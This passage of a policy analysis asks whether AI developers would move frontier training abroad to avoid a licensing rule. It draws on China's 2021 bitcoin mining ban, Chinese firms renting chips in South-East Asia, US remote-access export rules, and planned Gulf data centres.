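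Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so no company had to act on the threat to leave. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and size without considering how people would use them, so the veto does not show that he believed the warnings that developers would leave. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. But SB 53 places little burden on them and gives the state no power to block a model, so their staying is weak evidence of what they would do if a government could refuse them permission.

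## China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining: a measured relocation of computing

Unlike SB 1047, China's ban on bitcoin mining took effect, in 2021, and researchers tracked the computing month by month as it moved.

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central issuer. Computers around the world, known as miners, compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger, and the winner earns new bitcoins. To win, a machine must find a number that satisfies a mathematical condition, and the only way to find it is trial and error. Each guess is independent of the others, so the machine needs electricity and a modest internet connection but almost no contact with the machines beside it. Mining can therefore run nearly anywhere, and it tends to go where electricity is cheap. The industry measures capacity by hashrate, the number of guesses made per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18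 guesses per second.

Chinese miners were used to moving. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes a yearly migration from coal power in Xinjiang to cheap rainy-season hydropower in Sichuan. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the 2020 rainy season.

### What China prohibited

In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, publicly demanded an end to bitcoin mining. Local governments in Yunnan, Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan responded with their own measures, according to Baker McKenzie's *China's Central Bank Declares All Cryptocurrency Transactions Illegal* (2021). In September, 11 central authorities issued a national notice. It forbade new projects, including any disguised as data centres, and set out to close existing ones by cutting off their power, finance and tax support, according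 to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). The stated aim was to save energy and reduce carbon emissions. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the ban on new projects would count in assessments of government performance.

The ban was a place rule because all these measures applied to mining inside China. It offered no permit that a careful miner could apply for, so it is evidence about relocation but not about screening applicants.

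### The Cambridge data

The best record of the move comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The table combines figures from Rauchs's July article and two later updates, Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) and the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of world mining capacity | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
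| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share was already falling well before the ban, and American mining capacity grew from 15.7 to 26.2 EH/s in the first half of 2021. Some of the later shift would probably have happened without the ban.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining takes place from data supplied by mining pools, rather than by observing sites directly. Most miners join these pools, which combine the work of many machines and divide the rewards. Three or four pools gave the centre estimates, based on internet addresses, of how their members' capacity was distributed between countries, and the centre assumed that all other miners' capacity was distributed in the same way. The centre acknowledges in its *Methodology* that these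 pools represented only 32–38 per cent of world capacity and that most of them used to have their headquarters in China.

The method also fails when miners use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. The August 2021 data put more than 9 per cent of world mining in Ireland and Germany, where the centre knows of no significant mines. China's measured share was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3 per cent in September. The centre doubts miners could have found or built hidden sites on that scale within a month. It thinks many had kept mining behind foreign addresses and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. If so, China's true share never reached zero, and the August shares of some other countries are too high.

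### How much of the mining moved

Analysts can estimate total capacity from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, without relying on miners' addresses. Capacity fell by 38 per cent in June 2021. Rauchs notes that this roughly matched China's share before the crackdown, so most Chinese machines must really have stopped. Capacity reached its low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December, about six months later, it had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

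The total could recover without all the Chinese machines going abroad. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021), which draws on the Cambridge data, puts Chinese capacity in May at 70.9 EH/s, or 44 per cent of the total. Other countries therefore had about 90 EH/s in May, and by August they had about 121 EH/s. The increase of 31 EH/s equals 43 per cent of China's capacity in May. This is probably an upper limit on leakage at that point, because it includes new machines and Chinese miners using foreign addresses.

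Between May 2021 and January 2022, mining capacity outside China grew by about 58 EH/s, while capacity inside China fell by 31 EH/s. On these figures, nearly half the growth abroad did not replace lost Chinese capacity and presumably came from new machines. Bitcoin's design encourages such growth because the network pays the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them, so each remaining machine earned more when the Chinese ones stopped. AI developers would also gain if a rival were refused a permit, but they would have to build a model good enough to win the rival's customers.

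A large part of the industry stayed in China. The January 2022 share corresponds to about 40 EH/s, or 56 per cent of China's level in May 2021. Underground miners used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over small, scattered sites. The authorities kept looking for them. In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told data-centre operators to search their own sites and sign pledges not to mine (*关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*, 2022). Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

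The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* still ends in January 2022. More recent estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), a Luxor publication, put China's share at 14.1 per cent in late 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts it at 12.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 but does not explain how Luxor estimates its country figures. The 2026 share is about 115 EH/s, more than China had before the ban, although newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity. Philpot says enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing underground capacity, and Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) mentions rumours of police raids there.

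### The places that received the machines

The United States gained the most mining. The peer-reviewed study *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems* (Gill, Stinner and Tyrell, 2026) identified 112 American sites operating at the end of 2024, with a combined capacity of about 9,200 megawatts, more than half of it in Texas. Of the factors tested, only the industrial electricity price predicted which states miners chose. Within Texas, miners favoured counties with plenty of generating capacity, and in Milam County they took over a former aluminium works that already had a powerful grid connection.

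Gill and colleagues also compared electricity prices in Texan counties before and after miners arrived, using counties without mines as a control. Mining raised wholesale prices at night by 19.9 per cent, or about $8 per megawatt-hour, but had no reliable effect during the day. Estimates of national shares remain uncertain. Gill and colleagues calculate that the American sites could have supplied about 69 per cent of world capacity in early 2025, whereas Luxor estimates 38 per cent for the end of that year. The 69 per cent figure is probably too high because it assumes that every site used an efficient recent machine.

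Kazakhstan's mining capacity peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown during unrest in January 2022 then forced miners to suspend work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that the government then raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. According to Philpot, later restrictions included electricity rationing and compulsory sales of mined coins through the Astana International Financial Centre. Kazakhstan now has about 15 EH/s, less than 2 per cent of the world total, and has dropped out of the top ten mining countries. Its government recently changed course again with a decree that offers miners tax exemptions. An AI developer with a four- or five-year lease would face the same risk that its host country changes the rules.

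The ban may also have worsened the environmental harm it was meant to reduce. The Cambridge centre cites research in the journal *Joule* suggesting that bitcoin's environmental footprint grew after miners left China. Earlier forecasts depended heavily on where the miners would go. The preprint *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes a study by Sang and colleagues that tried two assumptions. Global emissions fell by 0.2 per cent if miners spread out in proportion to each country's existing share, but rose by 4.4 per cent if they chose the most profitable destinations.

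### Why AI training is harder to move

A threshold-scale run would need about 45–50 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a mine. The average American site in the data of Gill and colleagues has 82.5 megawatts, and the largest has 700. But miners can divide their work freely, so a hundred half-megawatt sheds can mine as well as one 50-megawatt site. In AI training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must constantly exchange results, so a developer needs them in one place or at a few sites with very fast links between them. That rules out most of the small sites where Chinese miners hid, and makes a training run much harder to conceal.

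Mines can also tolerate power cuts. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can switch off instantly when electricity is scarce and that the AI computing replacing them cannot yet do so. A developer can save a training run's progress and resume after a power cut, but idle chips still cost money. At $2–3 per chip-hour, a week without power would cost a run on 32,000 H100s about $11–16 million, so a grid like Kazakhstan's in late 2021 would suit few developers.

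Old bitcoin mines can still be useful for AI. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. They can reuse the land and the grid connection, but not the mining chips, which can only mine.

Export controls on chips could also make it harder to move training abroad. Chinese miners owned their machines and shipped them abroad in containers, which the ban did not prevent. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so it could back a training permit by refusing to let developers take their chips abroad. This would not stop a developer from renting chips that are already abroad, unless the rule also covered their use.

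A government can also keep an AI service out of its market more easily than it can keep out bitcoin. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* made it illegal for overseas exchanges to serve Chinese residents over the internet. A miner in Texas lost very little as a result, because the network pays every miner in the same coins and buyers elsewhere do not care where a coin was mined. The lost sales S in the break-even condition were therefore close to zero, as they are for an AI developer that gives its model weights away, but they would be far larger for a company that sells access to its model.

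### Why AI training is easier to move

Electricity is a miner's main operating cost, which limits where mining is profitable. It matters much less in AI training. A 45-megawatt site uses about 97,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $5 million, or roughly 3 per cent of the $140–210 million cost of the computing. Paying twice as much for power would therefore add only about 3 per cent to a developer's computing costs, so a developer has more freedom than a miner to choose a country for its laws.

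The biggest difference from mining is that an AI developer can rent chips abroad and use them remotely, while keeping its own chips at home for smaller experiments or for serving customers. Miners who wanted to keep using their machines after the ban had to find a site abroad, ship the machines there and wait for them to arrive.

*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, offers some evidence that a network recovers faster when its miners' hardware has other uses. It compares bitcoin with Ethereum, whose miners then used graphics processors, which can also train AI models. Owners of these general-purpose chips could resell them, put them to other work or move to a cloud service. The study measures how evenly each network's work was spread among participants. After the Chinese ban, bitcoin's score fell by about 0.21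 bits relative to Ethereum's, from around 3.7, and took more than six months to recover.

A second case in the study is closer to renting computing. In November 2022 the hosting company Hetzner shut down computers that validated transactions on Solana, a network whose participants pledge digital tokens instead of running mining machines. Participants could switch hosts within hours, and Solana's concentration score recovered in about 49 days. Both results are indirect, because the score doesn't measure location and the networks differ in other ways. An AI developer also needs a host with thousands of suitable chips free, which is much harder to find than a host for Solana.

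Running a bitcoin mine takes mainly technicians and electricians, whom an operator can hire in many places, while few people know how to manage a frontier training run. Having to move those few people with the chips would be a serious obstacle, but they can work remotely and leave the hardware to the host's technicians. Chinese AI developers already do this when they rent computing in South-East Asia.

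## Chinese developers training in South-East Asia

Chinese companies rent AI chips in South-East Asia because the United States will not let them import Nvidia's best ones. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in the region. The report, which The Irish Times republished as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Neither company responded to requests for comment.

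These people said that training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China. The companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. One operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" and said the arrangement was legal.

The H20 restriction seems to have sped up a move that had already begun. ByteDance had been leasing H100s in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance also use South-East Asian data centres to serve customers outside China, so the number of chips they rent there overstates how much they train there.

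The Financial Times' sources named one exception, DeepSeek, which trained in China. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans took effect, and Huawei had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to help it move to Chinese chips. In late 2025 the technology news site The Information alleged that DeepSeek was also using smuggled chips, so its lawful stock may not have been enough. Still, a developer with plenty of chips at home has much less reason to rent them abroad.

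Chinese developers still wanted to use chips abroad after they were allowed to import better ones. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Two months later, ByteDance was arranging to rent chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which the US still did not allow into China.

### How much computing the companies rented

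ByteDance's partner in that deal was Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023. Aolani planned to install about 36,000 Blackwell B200 chips in Malaysia for more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani then had only about $100 million of hardware, and that it was unclear who would pay for the expansion. ByteDance was also considering a smaller cluster in Indonesia.

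INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 chips in Indonesia in a deal worth about $100 million, according to Telepolis's Polish report *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

The table shows the estimated time each cluster would take to perform 10^26 operations, assuming 40 per cent utilisation, as before, and that one B200 is equivalent to 2.3 H100s.

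| Developer and place | Chips | Status in press reports | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | about 36,000 | Planned, with initial payments made | about 5 weeks |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | over 7,000 | Under consideration | about 6 months |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 2,300 | Rented | about 18 months |

Only the Malaysian cluster could finish a threshold-scale run within 90 days. But INF Tech's chips could complete a run at the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold, which is lower at 10^25 FLOP, in about eight weeks.

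The market appears to be much larger than these three deals. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne republished as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), and Alibaba's planned spending abroad was higher. Mint's *China’s AI race* converts Tencent's budget to $4.2 billion. That would pay for the computing in 20 to 30 threshold-scale runs at the prices assumed earlier, though Tencent would presumably use much of that computing to serve customers. These figures also come from unnamed sources.

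### Why renting was lawful

US export rules mainly controlled where chips went. Nvidia needed a licence to ship its advanced chips to China, or to a company headquartered in China, but usually did not need one to ship them to a Malaysian cloud company. The Malaysian company could then rent remote access to the chips to a Chinese customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had long accepted this kind of arrangement. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes this as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

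A rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered companies that only rented the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the companies and their suppliers generally assumed it did not. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule, would have closed much of this gap, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

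At the same time, BIS warned suppliers that they had to treat training for a Chinese company in a rented data centre as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign firm that trained a model with such uses for a Chinese company could be added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the parties named on it. Ordinary commercial training remained legal. When the Aolani deal became public, Nvidia said that the export rules allowed such clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

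### Efforts to close the gap

Members of Congress thought BIS needed new powers. EIN Presswire's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act*, a summary of a 2024 bill, stated that BIS had no authority to require licences or impose penalties when foreigners used American technology remotely. The House passed a later version of the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Senate had still not passed it by 17 November.

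The Commerce Department meanwhile tightened the rules in stages. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), required buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Later guidance confirmed that chips going to Chinese companies outside China needed a licence. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that data centres did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

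BIS (2026) announced a much broader rule on 15 November to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions by renting computing in third countries. The rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments.

Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a foreign data centre will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* puts this at 758 H100s or 334 B200s. On the earlier assumptions, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a tenant below the limit could not complete a threshold-scale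 run soon enough to be useful. BIS also adds together data centres that share a workload, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by dividing one run between several small sites.

Setting up a subsidiary elsewhere would not help a Chinese developer, because the rule depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator also needs authorisation if it later starts using installed chips to serve a restricted customer. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

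A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what users see on social media, if the exporter reports it to BIS. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

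The rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, and then claimed similar authority without one. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. That claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. If BIS is right, some rentals that suppliers considered lawful may have violated US rules.

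### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia had already introduced controls on the export, transit and transshipment of American AI chips in July 2025, but they did not stop foreign customers from using chips that stayed in the country.

The difference came up in the case of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for use in its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

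Six days later, after BIS had announced its rule, Johari told operators to comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By 24 November Malaysian agencies were checking Speedmatrix, and Johari referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the government promised to tell data centres not to host or serve companies on the American blacklist, and that it was negotiating with Washington over the rule.

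Malaysia's economy could suffer whether the country complies with the American restrictions or defies them. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and CIMB Bank's worst-case estimate is that the restrictions would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. Defying them could do more economic damage. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion.

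The government may struggle to enforce the rule even if it wants to. Johari's ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose these customers, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Some only provide the building and power, and may not know who uses the machines. Malaysia plans to make data centres declare chips that fall under US controls, and expects to put a data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

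Singapore's main publicised action was to arrest nine people in connection with suspected chip smuggling to China. That action does not affect a company that rents chips in a Singaporean data centre and leaves them there. The new American licence requirement affects Singapore more directly, because it covers the future supply of chips to any operator there without an American parent company.

### The first effects of the November rule

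Nvidia responded quickly by telling South-East Asian partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia also said it would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. BIS uses the same threshold in its reading of the 2023 rule.

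In early December Reuters reported that Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. None of the three had decided how much to move, because they did not yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Chinese chipmakers cannot meet the demand. The same rule makes it harder for them to have advanced chips made abroad, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some of their orders.

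Smaller developers may be worse off. The start-up Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next main model, and Moonshot AI warned that without foreign computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. These are early reports, and companies that want a licence have reason to stress the damage, but they suggest that an input rule can slow developers who had easily got round a rule on shipments. Some of the work will probably move back to China, onto chips that the United States does not control.

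### What the case shows about a permit

Chinese developers moved training runs to South-East Asia within months of the H20 restriction because suitable data centres were already available to rent there. An American laboratory that wanted to avoid a rule based on where training takes place could do the same if it found a large enough cluster abroad.

The case is much weaker evidence on whether a laboratory would move abroad to avoid a safety review. Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad to get better chips, and the Chinese government did not forbid it. They gave up no sales at home and, as far as anyone knew at the time, risked no penalties, so the drawbacks to count in the break-even condition were little more than the rent and the trouble of working with a distant site. An American company that moved to avoid a permit could face both penalties and lost sales.

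China arguably had a reason to object to its companies training abroad, since it wants them to depend less on American technology. Its import approvals gave it no control over the chips they rented, because those chips never entered China. But it could have required developers headquartered in China, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, to get permission before training abroad. It could also have barred them from offering foreign-trained models in China, which would have put at risk the roughly three-quarters of its revenue that ByteDance earns there.

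China's existing data rules keep some training in the country. According to the Financial Times, companies may not move private data abroad, so a developer has to customise a model in China if it uses a local client's data. But a company can still train the general model, the stage that uses the most computing, in Malaysia on public text, then bring the weights back to China and adapt them for a bank or hospital.

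The United States would gain even less from a similar data rule, because a laboratory could collect much of its training text from the public internet wherever it trained. Restricting exports of training code and unfinished model weights would affect every run but also interfere with ordinary work between a company's offices. ByteDance, for example, has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

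Control over chips is a stronger tool, which the United States has and China lacked. BIS could require foreign data centres to check that any American customer training above the threshold holds a permit, much as they must now check for Chinese owners. The November rule does not require this. It restricts customers from China and other embargoed countries, and exempts American companies from the licence requirement in Malaysia and Singapore. If Chinese tenants have to leave those data centres, an American laboratory that wants to avoid a permit at home could find it easier to rent there.

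## Data centres in the Gulf as an alternative place to train

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each plan several gigawatts of AI computing, mostly with American chips, and both want American customers. A developer that failed to get a training permit in the United States might try to train in the Gulf instead. Whether it could depends on how much of the planned computing has been built and how much control the US government keeps over the chips.

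### How computing is spread between countries

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries the remaining tenth, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Pilz and colleagues. Their data on China was patchy. They also point out that a cluster's location does not determine who owns it or can use it, since many clusters serve cloud customers and some belong to foreign companies.

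Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share lower, at about 11 per cent. But this figure measures power rather than performance, and comes from records of who owns the chips rather than where they are, so the difference from the 2025 estimate may not be a real decline.

Sites big enough for a threshold-scale run are common. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. They average about 159 megawatts, more than three times what the run needs. However, the five largest are all in the United States, and some of the foreign ones are not for rent. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China had the capacity of about 66,000 H100s in September 2025. That is enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks, but Alibaba uses the site itself.

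In research at the University of Oxford, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census of public cloud computing to find which countries have AI chips that the public can rent. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the census, which divides the world into a "Compute North", with enough advanced chips to develop AI, a "Compute South", whose chips are suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A developer without its own foreign data centre would have to rent chips in the Compute North, where a few countries have most of them. But a census of public clouds can miss sites built for one large customer, such as the biggest project in the Gulf.

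Governments and companies have announced much more. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It still forecasts that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have only about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing by the end of the decade.

### Stargate UAE

The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its developer is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion. Under the arrangement announced in May 2025, G42 pays for the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle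 operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*.

By August 2026, Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment inside. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said in *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. In October, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* (El Colombiano) described this first phase as nearly finished.

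Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November, still listed no operating capacity. It projected that both buildings would open in December, but its latest satellite image was a year old, so that date depends heavily on what the builder says. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, had fallen more than a year behind schedule.

The research firm TrendForce estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE should hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Epoch AI puts the first phase's capacity at 253,000 H100-equivalents. The full one-gigawatt site would reach about two million, probably around January 2028, although in November 2025 Epoch AI saw no clear sign that work on a third building had started.

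OpenAI already runs its models on chips in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) describes this as inference, which means using finished models to answer users' requests. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained a frontier model in the country.

Other developers may find little spare capacity. Khazna had around 300 megawatts operating across the UAE in August and almost 370 more under construction, but Jasmin said customers had already leased it. Some of this capacity may serve ordinary cloud computing and have few AI chips. In October 2025 G42 was also in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and other American companies about the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

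### Humain

Saudi Arabia set up its national AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Since 1 November 2026, the Public Investment Fund, the state's main investment fund, has owned 51 per cent of Humain and the oil company Saudi Aramco has owned 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

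Humain has much less computing power than it plans to have. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Humain had opened a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and a second system on AMD chips. Humain gave no total for either. In October it agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 megawatts of computing, or about 27,000 chips. The first 14 megawatts, with about 6,000 B300s, were due to start arriving before the end of the year.

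The rest would use Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of these 70 megawatts are for an unnamed American client's "advanced AI workloads", starting in June. That would be enough for a threshold-scale run, so an American developer may have a suitable site in Saudi Arabia within a year, though the companies still need to sign final agreements.

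Humain is also planning a campus with the developer DataVolt at Oxagon, the industrial zone of the new city of Neom. DataVolt will own and operate the site. Its first phase is 360 megawatts, of which 100 are under construction. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts from late 2027, and would install its own Nvidia systems there for customers around the world, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. An AI developer could then rent chips at Neom from Nebius without dealing with Humain.

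Humain's target for 2027 is 1.7 gigawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Using that much power would take 500,000 to 700,000 chips, at the power per chip in the October order. Humain had earlier expected to need 400,000 chips over four years. Tenants may bring some of their own chips, but the October order and the construction at Neom together account for only about a tenth of the target.

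The table shows how long each site would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP and one of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the unofficial guess for a 2026 frontier model. It assumes 40 per cent utilisation, as before, and counts each B300 or Rubin chip as 2.5 H100s. Rubin chips should be faster than that, so the times for the American client are upper limits.

| Site | Power | Expected start | 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
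|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | December 2026 | 11 days | 5 months |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW | January 2028 | under 2 days | 19 days |
| Humain, first B300 chips | 14 MW | late 2026 | 6 months | 7 years |
| Humain, American client | 50 MW | June 2027 | 11 weeks | under 3 years |

At the end of 2026, only the first phase of Stargate UAE comes close to hosting a frontier run. A run there would take five months, which is slow but possible. American sites will keep growing in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s, which is more than the completed Stargate UAE would have.

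### The terms of American chip sales

US companies used to need a licence from the Commerce Department for each export of advanced chips to the UAE. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that approval could take months and was often delayed.

The first large agreement, in May 2025, allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, according to The Decoder. In return, the UAE agreed to help build equivalent AI infrastructure in the United States. Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

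On 14 July 2026 BIS published a rule that removed the licence requirement for buyers on a three-part approved list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that all other buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

- UAE government agencies, but not their contractors or state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
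- Emirati companies that BIS approves one by one, after considering US security and foreign policy and the company's record of compliance.

G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, until around 10 April 2027. By then, they must have become American companies or applied to stay on the list. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the discussions, reports that Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors.

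Anthropic is not on the list. It could still rent chips in the UAE from Amazon or Google, but it could not import its own without a licence. The Emirati investment firm MGX is not on the list either, but BIS has promised to "favorably review" its applications, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

The published terms cover who receives the chips but do not require American companies to get approval for the models they train on those chips. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders cannot check what earlier licences required for physical security or the protection of model weights.

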